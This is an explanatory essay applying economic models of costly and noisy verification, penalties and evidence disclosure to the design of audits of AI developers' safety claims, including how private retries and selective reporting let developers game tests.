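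Developers that claim to be type 2 or 3 can have restricted release without a test. The hard part is choosing a test for claim 1:

- With Attack 1, type 3 claims to be type 1, passes and gets full release.
- With Attack 2, type 2 does the same.
- With Attack 3, type 1 itself fails. The auditor would have to give full release to developers that fail, and then everyone would fail on purpose.

Now suppose the auditor tosses a fair coin to choose between Attacks 1 and 2, gives full release to developers that pass, and refuses those that fail. Type 1 passes either way. Types 2 and 3 each withstand only one of the two attacks, so lying gets them 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 they get by telling the truth. The coin toss removes any gain from lying whenever restricted release is worth at least half as much as full release.

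A lottery also helps with claim M in the main example. Suppose the auditor wants 70% of truthful middling developers to succeed. Weak developers that claim M will then succeed at least 52% of the time with Test A alone and at least 52.5% of the time with Test B alone. If the auditor instead gives Test A with probability one-third and Test B with probability two-thirds, and approves only developers that pass, middling developers still succeed 70% of the time, but weak ones succeed only 46.7% of the time. If weak developers could get something worth half a restricted release by telling the truth, they would lie under either test alone but not under the lottery.

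The lottery works because it lets the auditor act on every result. With either test alone, the auditor can reach 70% only by ignoring some results, for example by approving some developers that fail Test A.

### Inspecting one thing out of several

The auditor in the examples so far lacks good tests, but it may also lack time. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can check only one of several facts before deciding whether to grant a speaker's request. In one of their examples, an employer has time to interview only one of a job candidate's two previous employers. The check is always accurate. The speaker wants the request granted whatever the facts are, and the listener wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible.

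Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which either works or does not, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The auditor wants to approve the developer if at least two safeguards work, but can inspect only one. One of the best fixed rules is to approve any developer that can show that safeguard 1 works or that safeguard 2 works. This rule approves every developer that deserves it, but it also wrongly approves developers where only safeguard 1 or only safeguard 2 works, so it errs in two of the eight combinations.

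Random inspection does better. The auditor asks the developer to name two working safeguards, tosses a coin to choose which one to inspect, and approves the developer if that one works. Developers with two or three working safeguards always pass. The three types with only one can name it along with a broken one, and each passes half the time. The average error rate is 1.5 in 8.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. Their proof compares a deserving developer, whose safeguards 1 and 2 both work, with two undeserving ones, one where only safeguard 1 works and one where only safeguard 2 works. Both undeserving developers can make the same claim as the deserving one. If the auditor inspects safeguard 1, it cannot tell the deserving developer from the one where only safeguard 1 works. If it inspects safeguard 2, it cannot tell the deserving developer from the one where only safeguard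 2 works. Inspecting safeguard 3 does not distinguish the deserving developer from either. So whatever the auditor does, it either refuses the deserving developer or approves at least one of the others. The probabilities of a wrong decision about these three developers must therefore add up to at least 1, which Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle.

The same holds for each of the three pairs of working safeguards. Adding the three inequalities counts each one-safeguard type twice, so the total number of errors is at least 1.5.

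The advantage of random inspection can be much larger. Suppose a developer has two layers of safeguards, each using one of ten methods, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. The auditor wants to approve developers whose layers use different methods, but it can look at only one layer. It can't tell from one method whether the other is different. But if the developer must name both methods before the auditor picks a layer at random, a developer with two identical layers has to lie about one of them to be approved, and the auditor detects the lie half the time. The error rate is then 5 in 100, compared with at least 9 in 100 under any fixed rule.

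Random inspection does not always help. Suppose there are two safeguards, each works half the time, and the auditor wants both to work. Inspecting one at random leads to one error in four on average, the same as always inspecting safeguard 1.

In other cases a fixed rule is better than inspecting a random safeguard. Suppose a developer has two safeguards with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the auditor wants to approve developers whose scores add up to at least 1. The best rule is to let the developer choose one safeguard to show, and to approve the developer if that safeguard scores at least 2/3. The auditor then makes the wrong decision one time in six. If the auditor instead asks for both scores and checks one at random, the decision is wrong one time in four.

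More generally, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a fixed rule of this kind is optimal for two evenly spread scores if a higher score never counts against a developer and the set of developers that deserve refusal is convex. Convexity means that if two developers deserve refusal, so does a developer whose scores are the average of theirs. In their example with 25 equally likely types, higher scores are always better but the refusal set is not convex. Random inspection then makes 4.5 errors on average, while every fixed rule makes at least 5.

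With two facts to check and finitely many types, the auditor never needs to randomize with anything more complicated than a fair coin. The auditor may not need to commit to the rule in advance, either. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the developer has an optimal strategy that makes it worthwhile for the auditor to follow the optimal rule without committing to it. Some undeserving developers still lie under this strategy, so a developer that fails a check has lied, whereas in Ball and Kattwinkel's truthful mechanisms only honest developers fail.

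### What to tell developers in advance

If each claim has a most discerning test, and preparation doesn't change the pass rates, the auditor can publish the test for each claim in advance without giving developers a reason to lie.

With a lottery, the auditor can publish the list of tests, the odds and the consequences of each result, but it must not reveal which test was drawn until the developer has made its claim. In the example with three attacks, if developers learned the result of the coin toss before making their claims, type 2 would claim to be type 1 whenever the coin selected Attack 2 and tell the truth otherwise. It would get 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, an average of 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 it gets from always being honest.

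The claim must also be binding. A developer that could withdraw its claim after seeing the test would be as well placed as one that knew the draw in advance. In the example with three safeguards, a developer with one working safeguard could keep withdrawing and reapplying until the auditor picked that one. All three types with only one working safeguard would eventually pass, and the error rate would rise from 1.5 in 8 to 3 in 8, higher than under the best fixed rule.

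Once the claim is binding, the auditor can reveal the test, as in Ball and Kattwinkel's model. Preventing developers from training for the test may be a separate reason to keep its content secret for longer.

### Combining tests

An auditor with more time can give several tests instead of one. Suppose it runs Test A twice, the runs are independent, and a developer must pass both. Strong developers pass with probability 0.9² = 0.81, middling ones with probability 0.25 and weak ones with probability 0.04. By Ball and Kattwinkel's definition, this two-run test is not more discerning for claim S than a single run, even though it is stricter.

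To restore strong developers' approval rate to 90%, the auditor would have to approve about 47% of developers that fail at least one of the two runs. Middling developers would then be approved 61% of the time and weak ones 49%, compared with 50% and 20% on a single run. The single-run test can't be converted to match the two-run test either, so neither can replace the other.

Requiring two passes throws information away. A developer that passes one run out of two gets the same result as one that passes neither, although strong developers often pass just one run and almost never fail both. If the auditor keeps the full count, the double test is at least as discerning as a single run. The auditor can approve developers with two passes, toss a coin for those with one, and refuse those with none. The auditor then approves strong developers 81% + 9% = 90% of the time, middling ones 50% and weak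 ones 20%, exactly as on a single run. The auditor can also use the full count to require two passes, or at least one.

How much the second run helps depends on how often the auditor wants strong developers to succeed. The table shows the lowest success rates the auditor can impose on other developers that claim S.

| Strong developers succeed | Middling, one run | Middling, two runs | Weak, one run | Weak, two runs |
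|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 45% | 25% | 18% | 4% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 75% | 64% | 60% | 29% |
| 99% | 95% | 75% | 92% | 36% |

At exactly 90%, the second run adds nothing. It helps a great deal when the auditor wants to be stricter, and even more when the auditor wants to avoid refusing strong developers. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but repeated attacks on the same safeguards may not be.

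When an auditor gives two different tests, A and B, a developer can deliberately fail a test it would have passed, but it cannot pass a test it would have failed. So Ball and Kattwinkel require only that a developer never do better by failing deliberately. Passing both tests must be worth at least as much as passing either one, and passing one must be worth at least as much as passing neither. Passing only A and passing only B have no natural order, so the auditor can choose which to treat as better.

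For claim M, suppose the auditor gives both tests, their results are independent, and it approves everyone who passes Test A and half of those who pass only Test B. It then approves 70% of middling developers and 44% of weak ones. It would approve 52% of weak developers using only the better single test, and 46.7% using one test chosen at random for each developer. Choosing at random therefore brings about two-thirds of the benefit of giving both tests.

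### Spreading a limited budget

Economists have studied the cost of checking since the 1970s, mostly for checks that always reveal the truth. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, set out a one-agent version of a model that Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman published in 2014. A principal decides whether to give an agent something valuable, and can pay to check the agent's claim. Let p(s) be the total probability that an agent claiming s gets the good, and q(s) the probability that the principal checks the claim first and then hands over the good. A liar gets the good only if the principal does not check, so truth-telling requires

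p(s) ≥ p(s′) − q(s′) for every true type s and every false claim s′.

Under the optimal rule, the principal either gives the good to everyone without checking, or checks every agent whose claimed value is high enough to justify the check and gives nothing to the rest.

Suppose strong (S), middling and weak developers are equally common. Relative to refusing, approving a strong developer is worth +9 to the auditor, a middling one −1 and a weak one −5. Approving everyone is worth 1 on average. Checking every claim of S at cost c, and approving only those that prove true, is worth (9 − c)/3 on average. The auditor should check every claim of S if a check costs less than 6, and approve everyone if it costs more.

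If the auditor checked only half of the claims to reduce costs, anyone could get approval half the time by lying. The auditor would then have to approve half of the developers that admitted to middling or weak safeguards, to keep them from lying. The result is a mixture of the two simple rules, so it is never better than the better of the two.

The auditor can check less often if honest developers get something too. Suppose every developer that claims M or W gets a restricted release, which middling and weak developers value at 0.6. If the auditor checks claims of S with probability q, and the check is never wrong, a liar gets full approval with probability 1 − q. These developers gain nothing by lying as long as the auditor checks at least 40% of the claims of S.

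In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study how to distribute audits among many agents, such as applicants for welfare benefits, loans or tax relief. They assume that there are so many agents that no single report affects the overall distribution, that an audit always detects a lie, and that the penalty for lying is at least as large as the payment for the claim. They also assume that if agents could settle into more than one pattern of behaviour, they will settle into the one that is worst for the principal.

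In this model, lying is worth the same to every agent (the payment for the false claim minus the expected penalty), but honesty is worth more to higher types. So agents below a cut-off claim to be a higher type, and agents above it tell the truth. No agent would lie to receive a smaller payment, so the auditor should spend nothing on checking the lowest claims.

In one of their examples, half of the agents are low types and half are high. An agent gets 1 for a low claim and 2 for a high claim, and loses 4 if caught lying. If the principal audits high claims with probability p, a low type gains by lying when 2 − 4p > 1, or when p is below 25%. At exactly 25%, low types are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie. The principal's payoff is then 0.25, compared with almost 1.875 if it audits very slightly more often. An auditor should therefore audit somewhat more often than the rate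 at which low types are indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

A principal with a fixed budget also needs capacity for more audits than it expects to run. Suppose this example has 100 agents. If they are all honest, 50 of them claim to be high types, and auditing slightly more than a quarter of those takes about 13 audits. But if the principal can run at most 25 audits, there is another stable outcome in which all 100 claim to be high types. Each agent then faces at most a 25% chance of an audit, so no low type gains by being honest. With a budget of more than 25 audits, the principal can threaten to audit enough of the 100 claims to make lying unprofitable, and it never has to carry out the threat.

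Das and colleagues also find that a principal that can buy as many audits as it likes gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before setting its audit rates, as long as penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments. And if every claim above some threshold earns the same approval, auditing all those claims at the same rate minimises the largest possible gain from lying.

Frontier AI differs from this model because its tests make mistakes and it has only a handful of developers, so a single false claim would noticeably change the distribution. Das and colleagues leave both noisy verification and finite numbers of agents to future work.

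Suppose the auditor faces a single developer and uses Test A instead of a perfect check, refusing the developer if it fails and approving it if it passes or is not tested. A middling developer that claims S passes half the time, so if the auditor tests with probability q, the developer succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5q. To lower this to 0.6, the auditor has to test 80% of claims, twice as many as with a perfect check. Strong developers are then approved 92% of the time. The outcome is the same as if the auditor tested every developer and approved one in five that failed, but it takes a fifth fewer tests. Test B would not work at any testing rate, because middling developers pass it 80% of the time and would keep claiming S unless failing brought a penalty beyond refusal.

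## How much do the consequences of failing matter?

If the only consequence of failing a test is a refusal, a developer with middling safeguards might as well claim strong ones and hope to pass. The auditor can change this by penalizing failure.

Suppose a developer gains V if the auditor upholds its claim of strong safeguards (S), and loses L if it fails the test. L covers everything that failing costs, such as a fine, a delayed release or lost customers. A developer that never makes the claim gets 0. If developers care only about their average payoff, type θ has nothing to gain from the claim when

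π(τ|θ)V ≤ (1 − π(τ|θ))L.

To deter a developer, the loss has to be at least V times the developer's odds of passing. On the expert attack (Test A), a middling developer passes half the time, so its odds are 1 to 1 and it stays away if the loss is at least V. Strong developers have odds of 9 to 1, so they still apply if the loss is no more than 9V. Any loss between V and 9V therefore keeps middling developers out while strong ones still apply. Weak developers have the lowest odds, so any loss that deters middling developers deters them too.

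On the benchmark (Test B), the odds of passing are 4 to 1 for middling developers and 19 to 1 for strong ones. If the law caps the loss at 2V, Test A can deter middling developers but Test B cannot. If the cap is below V, a single run of Test A won't deter them either, but the auditor could require two passes, as long as the runs are independent.

| Rule | Smallest loss that deters middling developers | Largest loss strong developers will risk | Strong developers' average gain at the smallest loss |
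|---|---|---|---|
| Pass Test A | V | 9V | 0.80V |
| Pass Test B | 4V | 19V | 0.75V |
| Pass Test A twice | V/3 | 4.3V | 0.75V |

Requiring a third pass would lower the limits to V/7 and 2.7V. Stricter rules therefore suit an auditor that can impose only small losses. However, the auditor would also refuse a larger share of strong developers, 27% with three passes compared with 19% with two.

Strong developers fail Test A twice as often as Test B, but they are better off with Test A because deterring middling developers requires a loss four times as large with Test B. When the loss is just large enough to deter middling developers, the share of V that strong developers gain on average depends only on the ratio of their failure rate to that of middling developers. Strong developers fail Test A one-fifth as often as middling developers and Test B one-quarter as often, so their average gain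 is four-fifths of V with Test A and three-quarters with Test B.

The auditor also has to estimate V, which the developer knows better. Suppose the auditor uses Test A and sets the loss at three times its estimate. Even if the pass rates are exactly right, the rule works only if the true V is between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. With Test B, even the best choice, a loss of about 8.7 times the estimate, fails if the estimate is wrong by more than a factor of about 2.2.

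### Rewards for honesty

The auditor can also give developers something to lose, such as a restricted release for any that admit to middling or weak safeguards. If a restricted release is worth 0.6V to a middling developer, as in the earlier examples, Test A keeps it honest even when the only consequence of failing is a refusal. With Test B, the loss from failing needed to deter it from lying falls from 4V to V.

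The upper limits fall as well. If strong developers also value a restricted release at 0.6V, they will claim S only if the loss is at most 3V with Test A or 7V with Test B. The auditor must also be willing to allow weak developers a restricted release, which might be unacceptable for the most dangerous models.

*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies agents competing for a prize when the penalty for a false claim is limited. With many agents, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks a winner at random. An agent below the threshold therefore has some chance of winning without lying.

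### Unlimited punishment

If punishments or payments are unlimited, a very poor test can be enough. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design*, study an agent that can report any type, where each lie has its own probability of escaping detection and its own fine. An agent caught lying loses its payment and pays the fine. The test never flags a truthful agent.

They prove that if every lie carries some risk of detection, the authority can implement any rule for assigning outcomes to types. Only undetectable lies restrict its choice of rule, as all lies do when there is no verification.

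The proof adds the same large bonus to every payment, and the authority withholds the bonus from anyone it catches lying, so fines aren't necessary. For example, suppose a false claim gains a developer V and the authority detects it 1% of the time. If the authority pays a bonus of 100V to every developer it doesn't catch, a liar gains V from the claim but loses an average of V in missed bonuses, so lying brings no net gain.

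Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, instead use fines to make honesty the best choice even for agents who cannot think through what others might do. The fine must be at least the possible gain from lying divided by the probability of detection. Liars keep their gain in this model, so the fine corresponds to V + L here. With Test A, which middling developers fail half the time, the fine must be at least 2V.

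A fine smaller than the gain from lying deters nobody, even when detection is certain. A larger fine lets the authority check fewer agents. With 100 agents and a fine of 20 times the largest possible gain, it needs to check only five on average. But Ferraioli and Ventre doubt that an authority could enforce fines large enough to make checks very rare.

Both models assume that honest agents never fail. Suppose strong developers pass a test 99.5% of the time and middling ones 99%. To deter middling developers from claiming to be strong without also deterring the strong ones, the loss from failing must be between 99V and 199V. At 99V, strong developers gain only half of V on average, and one in 200 loses 99V despite telling the truth.

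In principle, the auditor could make up for this by paying an extra V to every developer that passes and raising the loss for failing to 198V. Strong developers would then gain V on average, and middling ones nothing. So if developers care only about their average gain and can pay any loss, honest failures alone do not make the test useless. But real companies are likely to avoid a small chance of ruin, and the threat of losing 198V will not deter a company that cannot pay it. If the law capped the loss at 2V and there were no bonus, a middling developer could expect to gain 0.97V by lying, and this test would be almost worthless.

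*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* shows how much checking a larger penalty can save. Suppose agents report their competence on a scale from 0 to 1, checks are perfect, and everyone is guaranteed a grade of at least 0.2. Under the paper's optimal rule, the principal must check an agent that claims 0.8 with a probability that depends on the harshest grade it can give a liar:

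| Harshest grade for a liar | Probability of checking a claim of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| −1 | 33% |
| −4 | 12.5% |

If the harshest grade is 0 and there is no guaranteed minimum, the principal has to check every claim above 0. At the other extreme, it could check 1% of agents and give liars a grade of −200.

The problem is harder when checks make mistakes, because an honest agent may score below its true competence and will sometimes receive any penalty set for falling short. The paper's rules for this case therefore protect honest agents only on average. The paper conjectures that when the harshest grade is 0, no rule for noisy checks beats choosing at random between checking everyone and giving everyone the top grade.

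### A developer that can walk away

Ball and Kattwinkel apply their theory to a seller who cannot punish buyers. A buyer can leave after seeing the test result and owe nothing, which also rules out deposits. At worst, a buyer who lies does not get the good.

In this model, a buyer's type θ is the value it places on the good, which depends on its market segment. Buyers want to pass as a lower type to get a lower price. Truthful buyers always pass, and the authentication rate is

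α(θ′|θ) = e^(−λ|θ − θ′|).

Here λ is the precision of the verification, which can vary along the scale in the full model. If λ is 0, every lie passes. If λ is 2, a buyer that understates its value by 0.1 passes 82% of the time, and one that understates it by 0.5 passes 37%.

To decide which types to serve, the seller uses a quantity called the *virtual value*, which Roger Myerson introduced for auctions in 1981. It is the extra revenue from selling to a given type, after allowing for the effect on other buyers. A sale to type θ can bring in up to θ, but higher types could then claim to be θ, so the seller has to offer them a better deal. Verification makes this less costly, because a higher type ξ passes as θ only with probability α(θ|ξ). If f(θ) is the density of buyers of type θ, the new virtual value is

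φ(θ) = θ − (1/f(θ)) ∫ α(θ|ξ)f(ξ) dξ,

where the integral covers every type ξ above θ. Setting α to 1 gives Myerson's version, and as verification becomes perfect, φ(θ) approaches θ.

If φ increases with θ, the seller should serve every type whose virtual value is at least the cost of the good. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to produce. The lowest type served, θ*, then satisfies

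θ* = (1 − e^(−λ(1 − θ*)))/λ.

With no verification (λ = 0), θ* is 0.5.

| Precision λ | Lowest type served | Prices | Average profit per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 for everyone | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.30 |

With perfect verification, the seller would serve everyone, charge each buyer its full value, and make an average profit of 0.50.

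When λ is 2, a buyer that values the good at 1 pays 0.64 and keeps a gain of 0.36. If it claimed a value of 0.7, the price would be only 0.45, but it would pass the test 55% of the time, so its expected gain would fall to 0.30. The risk of losing the 0.36 deters the lie. A restricted release deters false claims in the same way, by giving honest developers a gain they would lose if they lied and failed the test.

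Ball and Kattwinkel also solve a version in which the seller can supply different quantities. Each type gets the quantity that would be efficient if its virtual value were its true value. An auditor could interpret quantity as how widely a developer may release its model, and the cost of supplying it as the expected harm to the public. If the cost of quantity q is q²/2, a type of 0.7 gets 0.40 without verification, 0.47 when λ is 2, and 0.70 with perfect verification. More precise tests would then justify wider release for every type except the highest, which already gets the efficient amount.

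But a profit-maximising seller is a poor stand-in for a regulator. When λ is 2, the seller turns away everyone who values the good at less than 0.36, even though supplying them would cost nothing, because serving them would mean charging everyone else less. A regulator that cares about safety has no such reason to refuse a harmless release. It also needs to know how dangerous a model is, which may have little to do with how much the developer would pay to release it.

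The direction of lying also differs, since buyers understate their value and developers exaggerate their safeguards. The exponential formula makes imitating a lower type as hard as imitating a higher one, which is not true of most safety tests. It also leaves out the possibility that someone telling the truth fails the test. The specific cutoffs and prices therefore do not carry over to AI audits.

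### The size of real penalties

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, caps civil penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that California and New York also cap the first penalty at $1 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York has the same $3 million limit for later violations.

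These penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. If a company at that threshold got a tenth of its revenue from one model, releasing that model a week early would bring in almost $1 million, before the cost of running it.

The Illinois Act does not make release conditional on passing an audit, so a developer may keep what it gained from a false claim. To deter a false claim, the penalty must then be at least the gain divided by the probability of paying it, as in Ferraioli and Ventre's model. Even if the state caught and fined every liar, a first penalty of $1 million could not deter a false claim worth more than that. If a middling developer had to pay only when it failed the test, the penalty would deter false claims worth up to $500,000 with Test A and $200,000 with Test B.

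Suppose a false claim was worth $100 million to a middling developer. With Test A, the penalties for failing would have to total $200 million. To reach that at the maximum rates, the state would have to prove 68 violations. The Act also has a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or correct a separate disclosure statement, but that is only $365,000 a year.

The Act penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, missing audits, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety framework, among other things, but it does not penalise a developer merely for failing a test. It also exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A strong developer that fails Test A by bad luck should therefore owe nothing, so the state could threaten a much larger penalty without discouraging honest claims. In this respect the Act resembles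 the model of Caragiannis and colleagues, in which truthful agents are never at risk.

The same exception makes it harder to punish liars, because a failed test does not prove bad faith. Suppose the state could prove bad faith against one in five of the middling developers that fail Test A. A middling developer that lied would then pay the penalty only 10% of the time, so the penalty would have to be ten times its gain to deter it. A $1 million penalty would deter only false claims worth up to $100,000.

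A failed audit could still cost a developer far more than the fine, because the developer has to publish a summary of the findings, and customers, investors and insurers may react. For a false claim worth tens of millions of dollars, those reactions would have to provide nearly all of the deterrence. Unlike the fine, they might also hurt an honest developer that fails by chance.

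## What should developers have to disclose?

A penalty for failing a test doesn't deter developers who can run the test in private and hide a bad result. The auditor therefore also needs rules about what developers must disclose, even though an old argument in economics implies that they would disclose everything anyway.

### Why silence can look like bad news

The argument concerns *hard evidence*, a document or result that only some types of sender can produce. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, explain that the sender in these models can leave things out but cannot lie, and that the receiver draws conclusions from any omissions.

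Suppose a third of developers have strong safeguards, a third middling and a third weak, and each holds a document that proves which it has. Customers would pay 10 for a model if they knew its safeguards were strong, 5 if middling and 3 if weak.

1. If no developer shows its document, customers pay the average, which is 6. A strong developer can get 10 by showing its document, so it does.
2. Customers now know that a silent developer is middling or weak, and they pay 4. A middling developer can get 5 by showing its document, so it does too.
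3. Only weak developers stay silent. Customers pay them 3, the same as if they had disclosed.

Economists call this *unravelling*. It happens only if disclosure costs nothing, every developer gains from a better reputation, and customers both know that the developer has a document to show and draw the right conclusion from silence.

Dye questioned the last assumption in 1985, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose a fifth of developers of each type have no document, perhaps because their tests are unfinished, and cannot prove that they have none. If a weak developer hides its document, customers cannot distinguish it from these developers. They pay it about 4.3, as they do any silent developer, which is more than it would get by disclosing. If more than 40% of developers had no document, middling developers would hide theirs as well.

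The same thing happens when quality varies continuously. Let q be the chance that a developer has nothing to show, and let F(x) be the share of developers with quality below x. Developers that have evidence hide it if their quality is below a threshold τ. An equation in Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, gives the threshold when disclosure is free:

q(E[x] − τ) = (1 − q) ∫ F(x) dx,

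where the integral runs from the lowest quality up to τ. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solution is τ = √q/(1 + √q).

| Chance of having nothing to show | Share of developers with evidence that hide it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 41% |

Even a 1% chance of an innocent explanation lets the worst 9% stay silent.

Disclosure costs can also prevent unravelling. If every developer has evidence but disclosing it costs 0.1 on the same scale, the worst 20% stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two obstacles by treating a lack of evidence as an infinite disclosure cost. In their model only the company knows its own cost, so outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or a good reason for secrecy. This helps to explain why the earnings forecasts they studied include many negative surprises, which the classic models rule out.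 They also show that unravelling can occur despite these costs if the worst cases are common and bad enough, because silence then looks so damaging that companies disclose despite the cost.

Unravelling can also fail when the receiver has only a few possible decisions, a problem that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyses. In an earlier example, an auditor with no other information did better to approve every developer than to refuse them all. Such an auditor approves developers that show nothing, so a strong developer gains nothing by showing its document. The auditor can change this by announcing that it will refuse any developer that shows nothing, provided developers believe the announcement.

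### One item that proves everything

In some of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, the auditor needed a lottery to choose which safeguard to inspect. The auditor would not need the lottery if a developer could hand over a single document covering all its safeguards. Economists call evidence *normal* when every agent has an item like this, one that proves as much as all the agent's evidence combined.

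Earlier models took the agent's evidence as given. Ben-Porath and colleagues study an agent that has to look for evidence and may not know what it will find. In the terms of an AI audit, their full protocol has seven stages:

1. The developer reports its type.
2. The auditor asks it to gather evidence in a particular way.
3. The developer gathers evidence in that way or another, and obtains a set of items.
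4. The developer reports which items it has.
5. The auditor asks for one of them.
6. The developer shows an item.
7. The auditor makes its decision.

An item can be a bundle of documents. The developer can lie at stages 1 and 4 and disobey at stages 3 and 6, so the best rule is hard to find.

Deciding what developers should have to disclose is easier when evidence is normal, meaning that every set of items a developer might obtain has a maximal item. An item is maximal in a set if any developer who has that item must also have everything else in the set. Showing the maximal item therefore proves that the developer has the whole set.

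Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that when evidence is normal, an auditor that always asks for the maximal item can achieve anything it could by asking for something else. This holds whatever the auditor and the developer want. Suppose the auditor sometimes asks for a lesser item m. It could ask for m\* instead, then decide as it would have after seeing m. Any developer that can show m\* also has m, so the change creates no new way to cheat. The developer always knows what the auditor will ask for, so the protocol no longer needs stages 4 and 5.

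An item can prove a developer's type without being maximal. In an example from the paper, adapted to AI, a strong developer always gets an attack report and half the time also gets a benchmark certificate. A weak developer gets only the certificate. The report proves that a developer is strong, but it doesn't prove that the developer has both items, because a strong developer without a certificate can show the same report.

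The evidence an auditor should ask for depends on its goal. Suppose every developer wants approval, but the auditor wants to approve only strong ones. The auditor must then ask developers that hold both a certificate and an attack report for the report. If it accepted the certificate instead, weak developers would show their certificates and falsely claim to have attack reports too.

Now suppose the auditor issues two licences, X and Y. Strong developers prefer X and weak ones prefer Y. The auditor wants to give X to every developer that obtained a certificate and Y to the others. It can do so by asking for the certificate. It cannot do so by asking developers with both items for the attack report:

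- The auditor must give X to anyone who shows a certificate, whatever else they claim. Otherwise weak developers would make whichever claim led to Y.
- A strong developer with both items can therefore get X by showing its certificate. It will show the attack report only if that also earns X.
- A strong developer with only the report will then claim to have both items, and will get X too.

The second goal is contrived, and an auditor that only wants to know the developer's type can ask for just the attack report. But if developers could show both items together, the pair would be maximal evidence, and the auditor could ask for it whatever its goal. This is a reason to ask for complete records rather than a developer's single best document.

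One request can be enough even when evidence is not normal. In another of the paper's examples, strong developers always have both items, while weak developers have the attack report less than half the time and the certificate the rest of the time. The auditor can always ask for the attack report, because weak developers are less likely to have it than the certificate.

With normal evidence, the model reduces to the simpler one described earlier, in which the developer chooses a source of evidence and the auditor sees what it produces. When the sources are Ball and Kattwinkel's tests, Ben-Porath and colleagues' ranking of sources is the same as the ranking of tests by how discerning they are. An auditor that can insist on a test and see the result can therefore rely on the earlier comparisons of Tests A and B. The theorem about maximal evidence also applies to developers that gather their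 evidence before they approach the auditor.

### Hidden retries

Suppose a developer may run Test A, the expert attack, three times in private and show the auditor only its best result. It will have a pass to show unless it fails all three runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of three failures is 0.1³ for a strong developer, 0.5³ for a middling one and 0.8³ for a weak one.

| Developer's type | One run | Best of three, in private | At least two passes in three, all visible |
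|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (S) | 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Middling (M) | 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Weak (W) | 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% |

With private retries, a weak developer is almost as likely to show a pass as a middling one is with a single run. If the three types are equally common, 33% of all developers are strong. Among those that show a pass, 56% are strong with a single run, but only 42% with private retries. After ten private runs, even a weak developer has an 89% chance of having a pass to show.

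Retrying is not harmful in itself. Compared with a single run, an auditor who sees all three results and requires two passes approves more strong developers, the same share of middling ones and about half as many weak ones.

The auditor does not need to see the failures. If it knows that nobody can run the test more than three times, it can ask for two passing reports and get the same outcome. But it must know the limit on the number of runs. Without a limit, a weak developer needs only ten runs on average to collect two passes.

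Ben-Porath and colleagues' theorem implies that an auditor loses nothing by asking a developer for every test result. But asking is not enough if the developer can delete results, because it will remove any failures that would count against it.

Hidden retries also weaken penalties. A loss equal to V, the value of a successful claim, deters a middling developer that gets one run. If the developer can submit the best of three results, the loss must be 7V to deter it. If it can drop the application after three failures, it never submits a failing result, so no penalty for failing will deter it. The cost of testing offers little protection, because a middling developer will keep trying unless each run costs more than half of V.

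A developer that passed on its first attempt would like to say so, but it cannot prove that it made no earlier attempts. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies this as a common reason for unravelling to fail: outsiders do not know how much evidence the sender has, and the sender cannot prove that it has no more.

Something similar has happened in AI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, let a few companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of this advantage can be legitimate, because one of the variants may really be better. But the paper's experiments on the live site indicate that submitting several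 variants can improve a company's ranking even when the models are identical.

A developer can also retry by changing the details of a test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices researchers make in such experiments, including prompts, sampling settings, and rules for reading and excluding answers. Three prompts, two sampling settings and three scoring rules make 18 versions of one test. If the results were independent, a weak developer with a 20% chance of passing each version would pass at least one 98% of the time. In practice the results would be correlated, so the true figure would be lower.

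### Auditor-run tests, logs and registration

The results of the economic papers suggest a ranking of disclosure rules for AI developers, though the papers do not give one. The ranking depends mainly on how easily a developer could tamper with the evidence.

The safest rule is for the auditor to choose and run the test. Rehearsing in private then does not make a developer more likely to pass, as long as the runs are independent and the developer has not trained on the test material. If a given version of a model always gets the same result, the runs are not independent, so a developer can rehearse with many versions and bring the one that passed. The auditor also has to make sure that the model it tests is the one the developer will release.

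If the developer runs the tests, the next best rule is to require a log of every run. The developer cannot hide a run if an outside body holds the test material and every run takes place on that body's computers. If the developer keeps the log, the auditor has to trust the developer not to delete entries or run the test somewhere else.

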